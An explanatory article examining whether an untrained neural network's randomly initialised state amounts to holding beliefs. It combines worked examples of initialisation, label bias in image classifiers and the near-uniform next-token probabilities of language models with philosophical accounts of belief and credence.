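# Whether an untrained neural network's initial state counts as holding beliefs

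## Untrained networks and the idea of belief

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function whose output for a given input depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Before training, a computer sets these weights at random. The untrained network has learned nothing, but it still produces outputs. An untrained image classifier returns a label for a photograph, and an untrained language model returns a probability for every possible next word of an unfinished sentence. An untrained network also favours some outputs over others and treats some inputs alike. Whether any of this amounts to belief depends partly on what such networks do and partly on what a belief is, and philosophers have several competing accounts of belief.

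### From a random draw to a first answer

A network's architecture is its fixed design, which consists of its layers, the connections between them, and the activation functions. These functions make each layer's output nonlinear, so that several layers can compute more than one layer could. Initialisation then sets the starting weights at random. A programmer can reproduce the same weights by reusing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. A forward pass sends an input through the layers to produce an output. It needs only an architecture and weights, so it can be run before training. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired output, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples.

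*A Visual Exploration of Random Neural Networks* (2022), an illustrated introduction, contains a network small enough to work through by hand. It has one layer, two inputs, weights of 0.4 and 1.0, and a constant of −0.3 (engineers call this constant a "bias term", which has nothing to do with prejudice). Its activation function, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 0.4x₁ + 1.0x₂ − 0.3

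Suppose these three numbers were drawn at random, and a programmer wants to use them to forecast rain. Let x₁ be 1 if the sky is cloudy and 0 if it is clear, and let x₂ be 1 if the air is humid and 0 if it is dry. The programmer reads the output as the probability of rain. The raw score z, before the sigmoid, is a logit.

| Sky | Air | Raw score | Forecast of rain, untrained | Forecast after one training step |
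|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | dry | −0.3 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| cloudy | dry | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| clear | humid | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| cloudy | humid | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

The untrained forecasts look sensible only by luck. A second draw, with weights of −0.8 and −0.5 and a constant of 0.2, gives 0.43 for the clear, humid day, where the first gave 0.67.

The last column shows the effect of training. Suppose it doesn't rain on the clear, humid day, so the right answer was 0 and the error is 0.67. A standard training rule, with its step size set to 1, subtracts from each weight the error times that weight's input. The humidity weight falls from 1.0 to 0.33 and the constant from −0.3 to −0.97. The cloud weight doesn't change, because its input was 0. The forecast for that day drops to 0.35, and the other three forecasts also drop, although the network was trained on only one day.

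Large networks also start with random weights, but their distribution is chosen more carefully. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the weights are random to break symmetry. If all the units in a layer began with identical weights, they would compute the same thing, receive the same corrections and stay identical. The spread of the weights matters too. For a plain layer with n inputs and n outputs, whose weights have mean 0 and standard deviation s, *A Visual Exploration of Random Neural Networks* derives that the squared length of the output is on average n·s² times the squared length of the input. With n = 100 and s = 0.2, that factor is 4, so the signal doubles in length at every layer and is about a thousand times too long after ten layers. Setting s to 1/√n keeps the length steady.

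In practice, the spreads are small. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) describes a rebuild of the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It has 124,439,808 parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers), most of which start from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.02. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the open language model OLMo 2, gives the same standard deviation for every parameter. OLMo 2's developers also ran 50 ordinary documents through a randomly initialised model to see whether the signal grew or shrank across the layers. Running real text through a model before it has learned anything is thus a routine engineering check.

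### What counts as a new model

People call a model "new" in at least three situations, but the question of whether an untrained network holds beliefs arises in only one of them, when all the weights are random.

Engineers also build new models from old ones. For example, they may take a network trained on millions of photographs and replace its last layer with a random one to sort X-rays. The first answers are as arbitrary as the rain forecasts above, but the other layers keep what they learned earlier, and anything belief-like in them may come from that training. A network called "untrained" can likewise be partly trained. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), the "untrained" runs have random numbers only in the inner blocks, while the input embedding, a table that turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, keeps its trained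 values.

A newly released language model has already been trained. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model whose parameters began as random draws with a standard deviation of 0.009 and which trained on 17 trillion tokens before its release. Evidence about belief in trained models does not carry over to their initial states. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked trained models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in medicine, a game of hidden roles and social science. A single inferred number per case, read as a degree of belief, predicted the answers to the remaining questions well for the most capable models, but much less well for less capable ones.

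One way to measure how much training changes a network is to list, for each input, the other inputs that produce the most similar internal states, and then compare these lists between networks. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) reports an average overlap of about 0.54 between untrained networks from different design families, but only 0.19 between pretrained and untrained networks. By this measure, untrained networks of different designs are more similar to each other than to trained networks.

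### Belief as an attitude to a proposition

In everyday English, "I believe" tends to signal either faith or doubt. Philosophers use the word more widely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), to believe something is roughly to take it to be the case, and most beliefs are mundane, such as that one has a head or that there is a coffee mug on the desk. A person can believe the mug is there without thinking about it.

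People believe propositions, which are true or false and can be expressed by declarative sentences. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, and belief is one of many. A farmer may hope that it will rain tomorrow, while a bride fears it and a meteorologist believes it. Describing a machine's beliefs therefore requires identifying both the proposition and the machine's attitude towards it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we knew which, the system might have that proposition as a goal, as part of its model of the world, or as a supposition for the sake of argument.

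Chalmers also suggests that lasting beliefs, the sort a person keeps while asleep, would be in a network's weights. Active judgements would be in its activations, the numbers that pass through the layers during a forward pass. An untrained network also has weights and activations, but whether they contain any beliefs or judgements is disputed.

Psychologists often study belief under other names. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, list "attitudes" and "cognitions" in social psychology, and "expectations" and "credences" in cognitive psychology. They suspect that researchers avoid the word "belief" because of its everyday connotations. Neuropsychologists who study placebos use the word more readily. They give some smokers cigarettes with nicotine and others cigarettes without, and misinform half of each group about which kind they have. In one such study, believing that one was getting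 nicotine did more to reduce cravings than actually getting it. Research under these other names can help with the question about networks, but a paper on what an infant or a video model "expects" may be describing a belief or something much weaker.

### The main accounts

No theory of belief is universally accepted. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper on getting AI systems to report what they know, adds that applying the word "belief" to machines is controversial because it risks treating them as human. The accounts below differ on what a system needs to believe a proposition P.

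To decide whether a system believes P, dispositionalists ask whether it is disposed to act and react as though P were true. Interpretationists ask whether an observer can predict the system well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. An untrained image classifier that gives every picture the same label is a difficult case for both views, because its output is completely regular and easy to predict.

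Credal accounts describe belief as a credence, a degree between 0 and 1, instead of a plain yes or no. An untrained language model is the natural test case for these accounts because it produces numbers in that range on its first forward pass.

Representationalists hold that a system believes P only if it has an internal state that represents P and plays the right role in how the system works. Some units in untrained networks respond more strongly to faces than to other objects, but on this view that response could count as a belief only if it represents something.

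Functionalists define a belief by its typical causes and effects. Evidence typically causes it, and together with a desire it leads to action. Applying this definition to the same language model before and after training allows a direct comparison.

Normativists also require that a belief be defective if it is false, and most of the other accounts can incorporate this requirement. Newly hatched chicks that expect hidden objects to persist illustrate it well, because their evolutionary history might make that expectation correct or incorrect. An untrained network's randomly drawn weights have no such history.

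Eliminativists deny that there are any beliefs. Paul Churchland thinks everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a prescientific theory of behaviour that neuroscience will replace, as chemistry replaced the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon give a version of the argument based on neural networks, which Mandelbaum and Ballarini mention. They argue that people ordinarily talk about each belief as a separate item that can cause an action by itself. A trained network stores everything it has learned across the same weights, so nobody can point to one part of it as the belief that dogs have fur. If human minds work like that, they contain no beliefs either.

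Eliminativism implies that an untrained network has no beliefs, but it implies the same about trained networks and human beings, so it doesn't help determine whether training makes a difference. A similar question remains even if we abandon the concept of belief. Chalmers allows that belief may be a crude category and proposes to engineer better ones, "generalized propositional attitudes", broad enough to include a thermostat's representation of the temperature. One can still ask whether random weights give rise to states of that sort. Their claim to such states is weaker than a thermostat's, because people build thermostats to track the temperature but don't draw random weights to track anything.

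### Bias, information and belief

Having a bias or carrying information is different from having a belief, though the three are easy to confuse. There is much better evidence that an untrained network has a bias and carries information than that it believes anything.

A bias here is a lean towards some outputs, or towards learning some patterns rather than others. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) examined networks with random weights to separate the effects of architecture from those of the training method, and found strong biases even in simple designs. The rain network also has a bias. Its single correction, on a clear, humid day, lowered the raw score for a cloudy, humid day by 1.34 but the score for a cloudy, dry day by only 0.67. This is because the humid day shares the humidity weight and the constant with the corrected case, while the dry day shares only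 the constant. The design produces this two-to-one ratio whatever the initial random weights.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What is there in the neural network before learning happens?*, describes structure of this kind in larger networks and calls the untrained network "already opinionated". This goes too far, because an opinion is a view that something is so, and a bias need not involve any such view. A loaded die lands on six more often than a fair one, but it has no opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a closer case: a chess program whose many separate strategies almost always lead it to bring its queen out early, though no line of its code contains that instruction. Most philosophers would not say that the program literally believes it should do so.

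One can define belief so that some biases qualify. The Alignment Forum post *wittgenstein and ml parameters vs architecture* does this by counting a model as believing a regularity whenever its outputs conform to it. It follows that a randomly initialised network can "know" things through its architecture, but this conclusion depends entirely on the definition.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove the claim about information in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They show that a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, gives different prompts different internal states at the last token, with probability one, as soon as its weights are randomly drawn. If the activation functions are smooth enough, the squared distance between the states for any two prompts is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or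 zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw has probability zero of landing in. Some setting of the weights always separates the two prompts, which rules out the first case.

An untrained transformer therefore maps "the cat is on the mat" and "the cat is not on the mat" to different internal states. The theorem does not show that the network treats either sentence as true. The result holds both before and after training, so preserving the input cannot be what gives a trained model any beliefs it may have. A tree's rings similarly carry information about its age, but the tree has no belief about its age that could be wrong.

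On most accounts, a belief is about some proposition and is mistaken if that proposition is false. The untrained rain network output 0.67 on a day that stayed dry, which looks like a poor forecast only because the programmer had labeled the output as the chance of rain. If the programmer had labeled it "dry" instead, the same weights would have produced the same 0.67, and the forecast would have looked fairly good. Training ordinarily rules out this choice of label by correcting the output against the actual weather, so anyone who thinks an untrained network has beliefs needs another way to say what they are about.

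## An untrained image classifier that gives every picture the same label

Unlike the rain network, which gave different forecasts for different weather, many untrained image classifiers give the same label to almost every picture, often with a probability close to 1. A person who said that every photograph in an album showed a dog would seem to hold a firm opinion about the album. The classifier is therefore a good test of dispositionalism and interpretationism, the two accounts of belief based mainly on behaviour.

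### Sorting dogs and cats with random weights

Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2024) named this tendency in *Initial Guessing Bias*. They gave small untrained networks the dog and cat photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each network had two convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across the picture. An activation function followed each of these layers, and then a pooling layer, which shrinks the result by replacing each patch of numbers with one number. The output layer had two nodes, "dog" and "cat", and the higher-scoring node gave the answer.

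The researchers drew the weights many times for each of two designs. One design used tanh, an S-shaped activation function with outputs between −1 and 1, and average pooling, which keeps the mean of each patch. Most of the resulting networks split the pictures about evenly between dogs and cats. The other design used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each patch. Most of these networks labelled nearly all the pictures dogs or nearly all of them cats. Averaged over many draws, each label still got half the pictures. So the design determines whether a network has a favourite label, with the choice of label depending on the random draw.

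Larger networks do this too. *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) reports that an untrained ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, gave one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes an average probability close to 1.

### Why the label hardly ever changes

Suppose we keep one draw of the weights and run many pictures through the network. The dog node's score varies from picture to picture around some mean, and the cat node's score varies around another. Each node's score is a weighted sum of the outputs of the hidden units, the units in the layer below, so its mean is

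mean score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

where each h is a hidden unit's average output over all the pictures and each w is the weight that connects that unit to the node. A ReLU unit never has a negative output, so its h is above zero. The weights are random, which makes the sum a random number too. The two nodes have different weights and so get different means. With tanh units and inputs centred on zero, positive and negative outputs cancel, every h is zero, and both means are zero whatever the weights. Francazi and colleagues prove that in a very wide network with one hidden layer and random inputs, the bias appears exactly when these averages differ from zero.

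How much the gap between the means matters depends on the spread, the standard deviation s of each node's score across pictures. If the two scores are normally distributed and vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of √2·s, and

share of pictures called dogs = Φ((dog mean − cat mean) / (√2·s))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Here are two invented cases:

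| Dog mean | Cat mean | Spread across pictures | Share called dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | 56% |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 99.8% |

The means are the same in both rows. In the first row, the variation between pictures is much larger than the gap of 0.2 between the means. In the second, the gap is four times the spread, so the cat node scores higher on only about 2 pictures in 1,000. Another draw is just as likely to produce the same two means swapped, and that network would label 99.8% of the pictures as cats.

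Francazi and colleagues measure the bias by γ, the variance of a node's mean score across draws divided by the variance of its score across pictures. *When Bias Meets Trainability* (Bassi, Baity-Jesi and colleagues, 2025) shows that when γ is 1, every split between the two labels is equally likely. Below 1, draws cluster around an even split, and above 1 they cluster at the extremes. When γ is 100, about four draws in five give at least 99% of the pictures to one label. For a single wide layer of ReLU units without pooling, fed with random noise, γ is 1/(π − 1), or about 0.47, so lopsided splits are common but near-unanimous ones are rare.

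Extra ReLU layers, larger max-pooling patches and inputs that aren't centred on zero, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, all increase γ. Depth only amplifies an existing bias, while pooling and off-centre inputs can also create one. Correlations between pixels add to the bias. Even the tanh design showed some bias when Francazi and colleagues used it to sort handwritten digits into odd and even.

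Bassi and colleagues further qualify the contrast between tanh and ReLU. They extend the theory to networks whose constants are also random, and find that deep tanh networks can be heavily biased too. The starting state that trains best is itself heavily biased, so a strong favourite is quite normal in a new network. Training works well when the corrections neither die out nor blow up on their way back through the layers, and the weight spreads that achieve this also make the internal states for different pictures increasingly alike with depth. In their experiments, the bias faded early in training.

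Many modern networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through. Batch normalisation adjusts each unit so that its values have mean zero and a standard spread over a batch of pictures. Layer normalisation adjusts all the units in a layer together, one picture at a time. Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, prove for ReLU networks that either kind gives a roughly even split between labels if it comes after the activation function. Batch normalisation does this by subtracting each unit's average output, the h that caused the bias. If placed before the activation function, batch normalisation leaves a weak bias that doesn't grow with depth, while layer normalisation lets the bias grow. An engineer can get rid of the constant "dog" answer by moving the normalisation layers, without ever showing the network a picture of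 a dog.

### Does the network behave like a believer?

Take a draw in which the dog node always scores higher. Does this network believe that the pictures show dogs?

Traditional dispositionalists define a belief by behavioural dispositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who believes P is disposed to agree when others say P, to show surprise if P turns out false, to accept what follows from P, and to rely on P in making plans. An objection that goes back at least to Roderick Chisholm is that behaviour also depends on a person's other beliefs and desires. People who believe it will rain take an umbrella only if they think it will keep them dry and they want to stay dry. A definition that includes these other states no longer explains belief in terms of behaviour alone.

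Recent dispositionalists accept this and no longer define belief purely by behaviour. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, says that to believe P is to be disposed to act and react in the ways characteristic of people who believe P. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will go there when they want one, say yes if asked, and conclude that there is beer in the house. They will also feel surprise, and not just show it, if the fridge is empty. The inner machinery that produces this pattern doesn't matter. Belief is also a matter of degree, like extraversion. A man who sincerely says that women are as intelligent as men, but is surprised whenever a woman says something clever, is somewhere between believing it and not.

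Someone who believed an album contained only pictures of dogs would be surprised to find a cat in it, would conclude that it was no use to someone looking for cats, and might fetch it for a child who liked dogs. The classifier does none of this, and it outputs "dog" even when its input isn't a picture. In many of their experiments, Francazi and colleagues gave their networks lists of 3,072 random numbers, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, and the networks still gave one label more often than the others.

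Giving every picture the same label is a stable disposition, which lets us predict the label for pictures the network has never received. Schwitzgebel's account is neutral about inner machinery, so we can't dismiss this disposition just because the weights are random. However, a rubber stamp engraved with "DOG" has the same disposition. It prints "DOG" on any photograph we press it against, and nobody thinks it has views about photographs. Schwitzgebel's account requires a whole pattern of dispositions, and the stamp and the classifier each have at most one disposition in that pattern.

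The classifier seems a poor candidate for even a faint in-between case. Schwitzgebel's examples are people who match a good part of the pattern and depart from the rest, while the classifier has only one match. Even that match is doubtful, because it depends on treating the output as an assertion that the picture shows a dog, and traditional dispositionalists count assent as a sign of belief only in someone who understands the language.

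The classifier has no further dispositions that some obstacle keeps from showing. In this it differs from a person who has just become paralysed, who can't walk to the fridge but would if they recovered, and who can still feel surprise and draw conclusions in the meantime. A defender might say that it is unfair to expect surprise from a system that can only produce labels, and that the classifier matches the pattern perfectly as far as its abilities go, but the stamp also meets that standard.

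Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject dispositionalism, partly because the same behaviour can have different causes. They discuss Ben, who learns from an email that a bridge on his way to work is closed. He tells his wife and works out another route, but the next morning he drives towards the bridge as usual. He may have acted on an old belief that this is his best route, or merely out of habit. To find out, Moore and Botterill would look at what produced the behaviour. We know that the classifier produced its label because one random sum came out larger than another. So the case for saying it has a belief is no stronger on their approach than on Schwitzgebel's.

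### Does it help to treat the network as a believer?

Interpretationists also start from behaviour, but they ask whether an observer can make good sense of it by attributing beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance when we apply the laws of physics, for example to work out a diver's path to the water. We take the design stance when we assume that a thing will work as it should, and so expect a jogger's pulse to rise on a hill. We take the intentional stance when we attribute beliefs and desires to a system and expect it to act rationally on them. For example, if Heddy is boarding up her windows and stocking up on food, we can make sense of this by supposing that she believes a hurricane is coming.

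Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if its behaviour is complex and hard to predict from the physical and design stances, but we can describe it fairly simply and accurately from the intentional stance. He accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would therefore have beliefs.

The intentional stance predicts every answer our classifier gives if we suppose that it believes everything is a dog and wants to tell the truth. It does equally well if we suppose that the classifier believes everything is a cat and wants to mislead us. Neither interpretation improves on the rule "it always outputs 'dog'", which predicts the same answers without attributing any beliefs or desires. Dennett allows that incompatible interpretations of the same behaviour can sometimes be equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. The classifier differs in this respect from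 Heddy, for whom most rival interpretations would do much worse than the one involving the hurricane.

The tanh network that splits the pictures evenly is harder to dismiss, because no such simple rule predicts its answers. Attributing beliefs to it about which pictures show dogs would help predict its answers if they tended to be right, but on average they don't. For every draw of the weights, there is an equally likely draw with the two output nodes' weights swapped, and that network gives the opposite answer to every picture. If one network gets 55% right, the other gets 45%, so the average over all draws is 50%.

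Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, imagines meeting a being whose language we don't know at all. We watch what it utters in which circumstances, and try to find beliefs and desires that make sense of its utterances. On his view, a being has beliefs if we could succeed, which requires a complex pattern of behaviour that we can usefully interpret as linguistic and rational. A speaker who makes the same sound in front of everything gives us almost no evidence of what the sound means. It might mean "dog", "picture" or "good morning". "Picture" would be the most charitable translation, since it would be true every time.

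### Swapping the names

A more direct reason to doubt that the classifier has beliefs about dogs is that its output nodes have only the names the programmer gave them, just as the rain network's output could equally have been labelled "dry". Suppose the programmer swaps the names in the list that assigns "dog" to node 0 and "cat" to node 1. The program now prints "cat" for every picture. If the network believed before the swap that the pictures showed dogs, it should now believe that they show cats. But the network, its inputs and its past are unchanged, so it more plausibly had neither belief.

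In some experiments in their 2026 paper, Francazi and colleagues renamed the classes in each run so that "class 0" was always the initial favourite. Otherwise, averaging over runs with different favourites would have hidden the effect. The renaming does no harm because the theory treats all the labels alike.

After training, the swap would make a classifier that was right about 95% of the pictures wrong about 95% of them. Before training, a classifier that gives every picture the same label gets exactly half of an equal mix of dogs and cats right under either list. As with the rain network, it takes training to make one list correct. When Pellegrino and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the usual error measure, the average probabilities of all ten classes first converged on about 0.1, which roughly eliminated the initial favourite's lead, and accuracy then rose across the classes. Training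 with another error measure, which leaves out pictures whose correct label has a probability of 0.1 or less, kept the initial favourite on top throughout.

Some philosophers would object that the lack of any change inside the network doesn't settle what it believes. They hold that what a state represents depends partly on its history of evolution or learning, so two systems could work the same way now and still represent different things. This is a fair point about minds in general, but random weights have no such history, so it doesn't support the claim that the network has beliefs about dogs.

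Another objection is that node 0 stands for dogs because the programmer means it to, just as a new fuel gauge is meant to show how full a tank is even before anyone has fitted it to a car. But the gauge already has a mechanism that will make its needle follow the fuel level once someone connects it. The network's random weights don't make node 0 track whether a picture shows a dog, and the programmer is counting on training to change them. Besides, few people would say that the gauge believes the tank is full.

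People choose the names in trained networks too, so the argument might seem to apply to them as well. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) studies small networks that sort points on a plane into four quadrants, and remarks that "any assignment of semantics is necessarily ours". A unit that appears to detect a single feature when we describe the points in one coordinate system appears to detect a mixture in another. This makes it hard to say what the inner units of a network represent. But one of Bleher's handcrafted networks sorts every test point into the right quadrant whichever coordinates we use, and its answers would be wrong if we swapped the names of its outputs.

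A harder case is a network that does slightly better than chance by luck. If one random draw of the weights labels 55% of the pictures correctly, "dog" is a somewhat better name for node 0 than "cat". A lucky draw may do even better if only the output layer is random, because the trained layers beneath it may already separate dogs from cats quite well. Francazi and colleagues found guessing bias in networks of this kind, which they made by replacing the output layers of ResNet-50 and two other trained networks with random ones. The swap argument is weaker here because one list of names fits better than the other, but the fit is still accidental. A stopped clock that happens to show the right time has no belief about the time, so anyone who says the network has a belief about dogs has to explain why an accidental match is enough.

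Swapping the names of the labels doesn't change how a network groups the pictures. The evenly split tanh network sorts them into two groups. If this sorting counted as believing that each picture belongs in its group, the belief could never be false, because each group is just whatever the network puts in it. The relabelling argument is weaker against parts of a network that respond to a recognisable kind of thing without anyone having named them, such as the units that respond to faces.

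## The first predictions of an untrained language model

The untrained image classifier gave almost every picture the same label, often with a probability close to 1. An untrained language model instead spreads its probability over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, so most tokens get a probability of roughly one in tens of thousands. These probabilities add up to 1, as a person's credences in a set of rival outcomes should, so credal accounts of belief might seem to fit the model well.

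### Nearly equal probabilities

The last layer of a language model turns the final internal state into one logit for each token. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides the result by the total over all tokens. If all the logits are equal, each of the V tokens in the vocabulary gets a probability of 1/V. The loss, the error measure that training reduces, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. So for equal logits

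loss = −ln(1/V) = ln V

whatever the next token was. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens this is 10.82, or 15.6 bits. Anyone could match that score without reading the text.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, calculate how close untrained models come to this. Suppose the final internal state is a list of w numbers (w is the model's width), which a normalisation layer has rescaled so that its squared length is w. If the output weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, each logit is a random sum with mean 0 and variance s² = σ²w. Over a large vocabulary, the average of e^z for such logits z is close to e^(s²/2). This gives

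probability of a token ≈ (1/V) · e^(z − s²/2)

expected loss ≈ ln V + s²/2

The extra s²/2 arises because an untrained model randomly assigns some tokens higher probability than others. These differences are unrelated to the text, so the model does slightly worse on average than one that assigns every token the same probability.

The excess loss is small in many recent designs. Engineers often use a scheme called μP, which lets them tune a small model and reuse the settings on a large one. It also makes s² inversely proportional to the model's width. In Schaeffer and Koyejo's example, s² is 0.1 at width 256 and about 0.006 at width 4,096. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the wider model's expected loss is 15 bits per token plus an excess of 0.0045 bits. These figures come from the formula, but a simulation with normally distributed logits matched the predicted excess to within 0.2%. Some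 engineers start all the output weights at zero, which gives every token exactly the same probability, whatever the text.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) followed models from several seeds through training and similarly found that the models began with "an initial uniform phase".

### A favourite token

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, seem to find the opposite. They fed sequences of random tokens to untrained transformers and recorded which token had the highest logit after each one. If every token were equally likely to come first, each would do so for about one sequence in 50,000. The table shows the actual rate for the token that came first most often.

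| Untrained model | Sequences won by the favourite token |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 12 layers | 2.6% to 6.75% |
| GPT-2 style, 1.2 billion parameters | 3.95% to 10.2% |
| LLaMA-2 style, 12 layers | 0.06% to 0.09% |

Each range covers two seeds and sequences of 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens, with 10,000 sequences per test. In the GPT-2 designs, the favourite token was the top prediction more often in the larger model and on longer sequences. The favourite depended on the seed. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, it was token number 23,062 with one seed and 20,694 with the other at all three lengths. In the smaller GPT-2 model, one of the two seeds produced a different favourite at each length.

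The cause is similar to that of the classifier's bias toward one label. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with small feed-forward networks that process each position separately. In GPT-2 these networks use GELU, an activation function much like ReLU, so their average output is not zero. They therefore shift the internal states for all sequences in the same direction, which depends only on the random weights.

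Li and colleagues measure this by the cosine similarity between the internal states for two unrelated inputs, which is 0 if the states are at right angles and 1 if they point the same way. For simplified ReLU layers, they prove that the expected similarity is 1/π, or about 0.32, after one layer and approaches 1 as layers are added. With tanh, the expected similarity stays at 0.

Attention strengthens the effect. In an untrained model, each position gives nearly equal weight to itself and all the positions before it, so attention roughly averages them. Averaging cancels much of what differs between tokens and keeps what they share. If a layer that averages T tokens follows one ReLU layer, the similarity rises to T/(T + π − 1), which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. A second ReLU layer instead would raise it only to 0.49. But attention can't start the process. In tests on 12-layer models, attention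 alone gave a similarity close to 0 and no favourite, the feed-forward networks alone gave 0.25, and the two together gave 0.46.

A token whose output weights happen to align with the shared direction gets a higher score on every sequence. Li and colleagues checked this in 100 randomly initialised models, and in 76% of them the best-aligned token was also the most frequent top prediction.

The LLaMA-2 figures hardly support the paper's claim that the preference is robust across designs. LLaMA-2's favourite token was the top prediction for 6 to 9 sequences out of 10,000, and chance alone would give the most frequently predicted token about 4 or 5. The preference is probably this weak because LLaMA-2's feed-forward networks multiply each activation by a second random sum, which is negative about as often as positive, so most of the shared push cancels out.

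### Why both findings hold

Li and colleagues count how often a token has the highest probability, while Schaeffer and Koyejo calculate how evenly the model spreads its probability. A token needs only a slightly higher logit than the others to have the highest probability. If we divided every logit by 100, the same token would still rank first on every sequence, but the probabilities would be almost equal.

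The smaller GPT-2 design has a width of 768 and output weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, so its logits have a standard deviation of 0.02 × √768, or about 0.554. The highest of 50,257 normally distributed logits, one per token, is usually a little over four standard deviations above the mean. A token four standard deviations above the mean gets about 8 times the uniform probability (e^(4 × 0.554 − 0.154) ≈ 7.9), which comes to about 0.016%.

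The 1.2-billion-parameter model has a width of 2,048, which makes s about 0.9. The same calculation gives the most likely token a probability of about 0.05%, or 25 times the uniform share. (Both estimates are rough, because these GPT-2 models reuse their input embedding as output weights, while the formula assumes the two are independent.) So a token can be the most likely one on 10.2% of sequences without having a probability much above 0.05% on any of them.

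Whether the favourite token shows up in the model's output depends on how a program uses the probabilities. A program that always prints the top token will print the favourite very often. One that draws tokens at random according to their probabilities will print the top token only about once in 2,000 draws, and its output will be gibberish.

### What makes a number a credence

A standard definition of someone's credence in a proposition is the most they would pay for a bet that returns 1 if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to $0.75 for a bet that returns $1 if it is open. The approach goes back to Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 proposed working out people's degrees of belief and their desires together from their preferences. *Standards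 for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that someone who would rather have a dollar if P is true than a dollar if Q is true is more confident of P than of Q.

A rational person's credences should also be coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of credences is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. A Dutch book is a combination of bets that is sure to win money from anyone who uses those credences as betting prices. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found Dutch books against the forecasts of all 15 trained models they tested. One model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a share price would fall slightly the next day, 0.3833 that it would rise slightly, and 0.8167 that it would do one or the other. A trader could buy bets on the first two outcomes for 0.7833,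 sell a bet on the third for 0.8167, and keep the difference whatever the share price did.

Scoring rules are another way to find out a person's credence. Suppose we ask for a number x and pay 1 − (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and 1 − x² if it is false. For someone whose credence is p, the expected payment is highest only when x equals p, so they do best by reporting p. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper. The loss used to train language models is also strictly proper, since its average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token comes next.

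An untrained model's next-token probabilities are coherent, but this is little evidence that the model has beliefs. Softmax always produces positive numbers that add up to 1, so whatever the model's weights are, no set of bets on the next token at its probabilities can guarantee a loss (a Dutch book). A printed table that assigned a probability of 1/V to each of V words would also be coherent. Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to any beliefs.

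Betting and payment don't apply directly to any language model. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we can offer a model money for accurate forecasts, but it can't receive the money and may not care about it. One could argue that training took the place of payment for a trained model, because it changed the weights to improve the score. That argument doesn't apply to an untrained model, because no score has yet influenced its probabilities.

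### Indifference, suspended judgement or no attitude

If we nevertheless read 1/V as a credence, the model resembles someone who holds one ticket in a fair lottery with 50,257 tickets. It also seems to follow the principle of indifference, the rule that we should divide our confidence equally among possibilities when we have no reason to prefer any of them.

Even on this reading, it is hard to say what the model believes. For any given token, such as "mat", the model gives a probability of 0.99998 that it won't come next. If a high enough credence were a belief, the model would believe of every token that it won't come next, while being certain that one of them will. The same puzzle arises with lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that many people find it natural to say that a sensible ticket holder doesn't believe the ticket will lose, despite a credence of 0.9999 that it will. Yet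 the same person may believe, with a lower credence, that their son is at school. So high credence may not be enough for belief.

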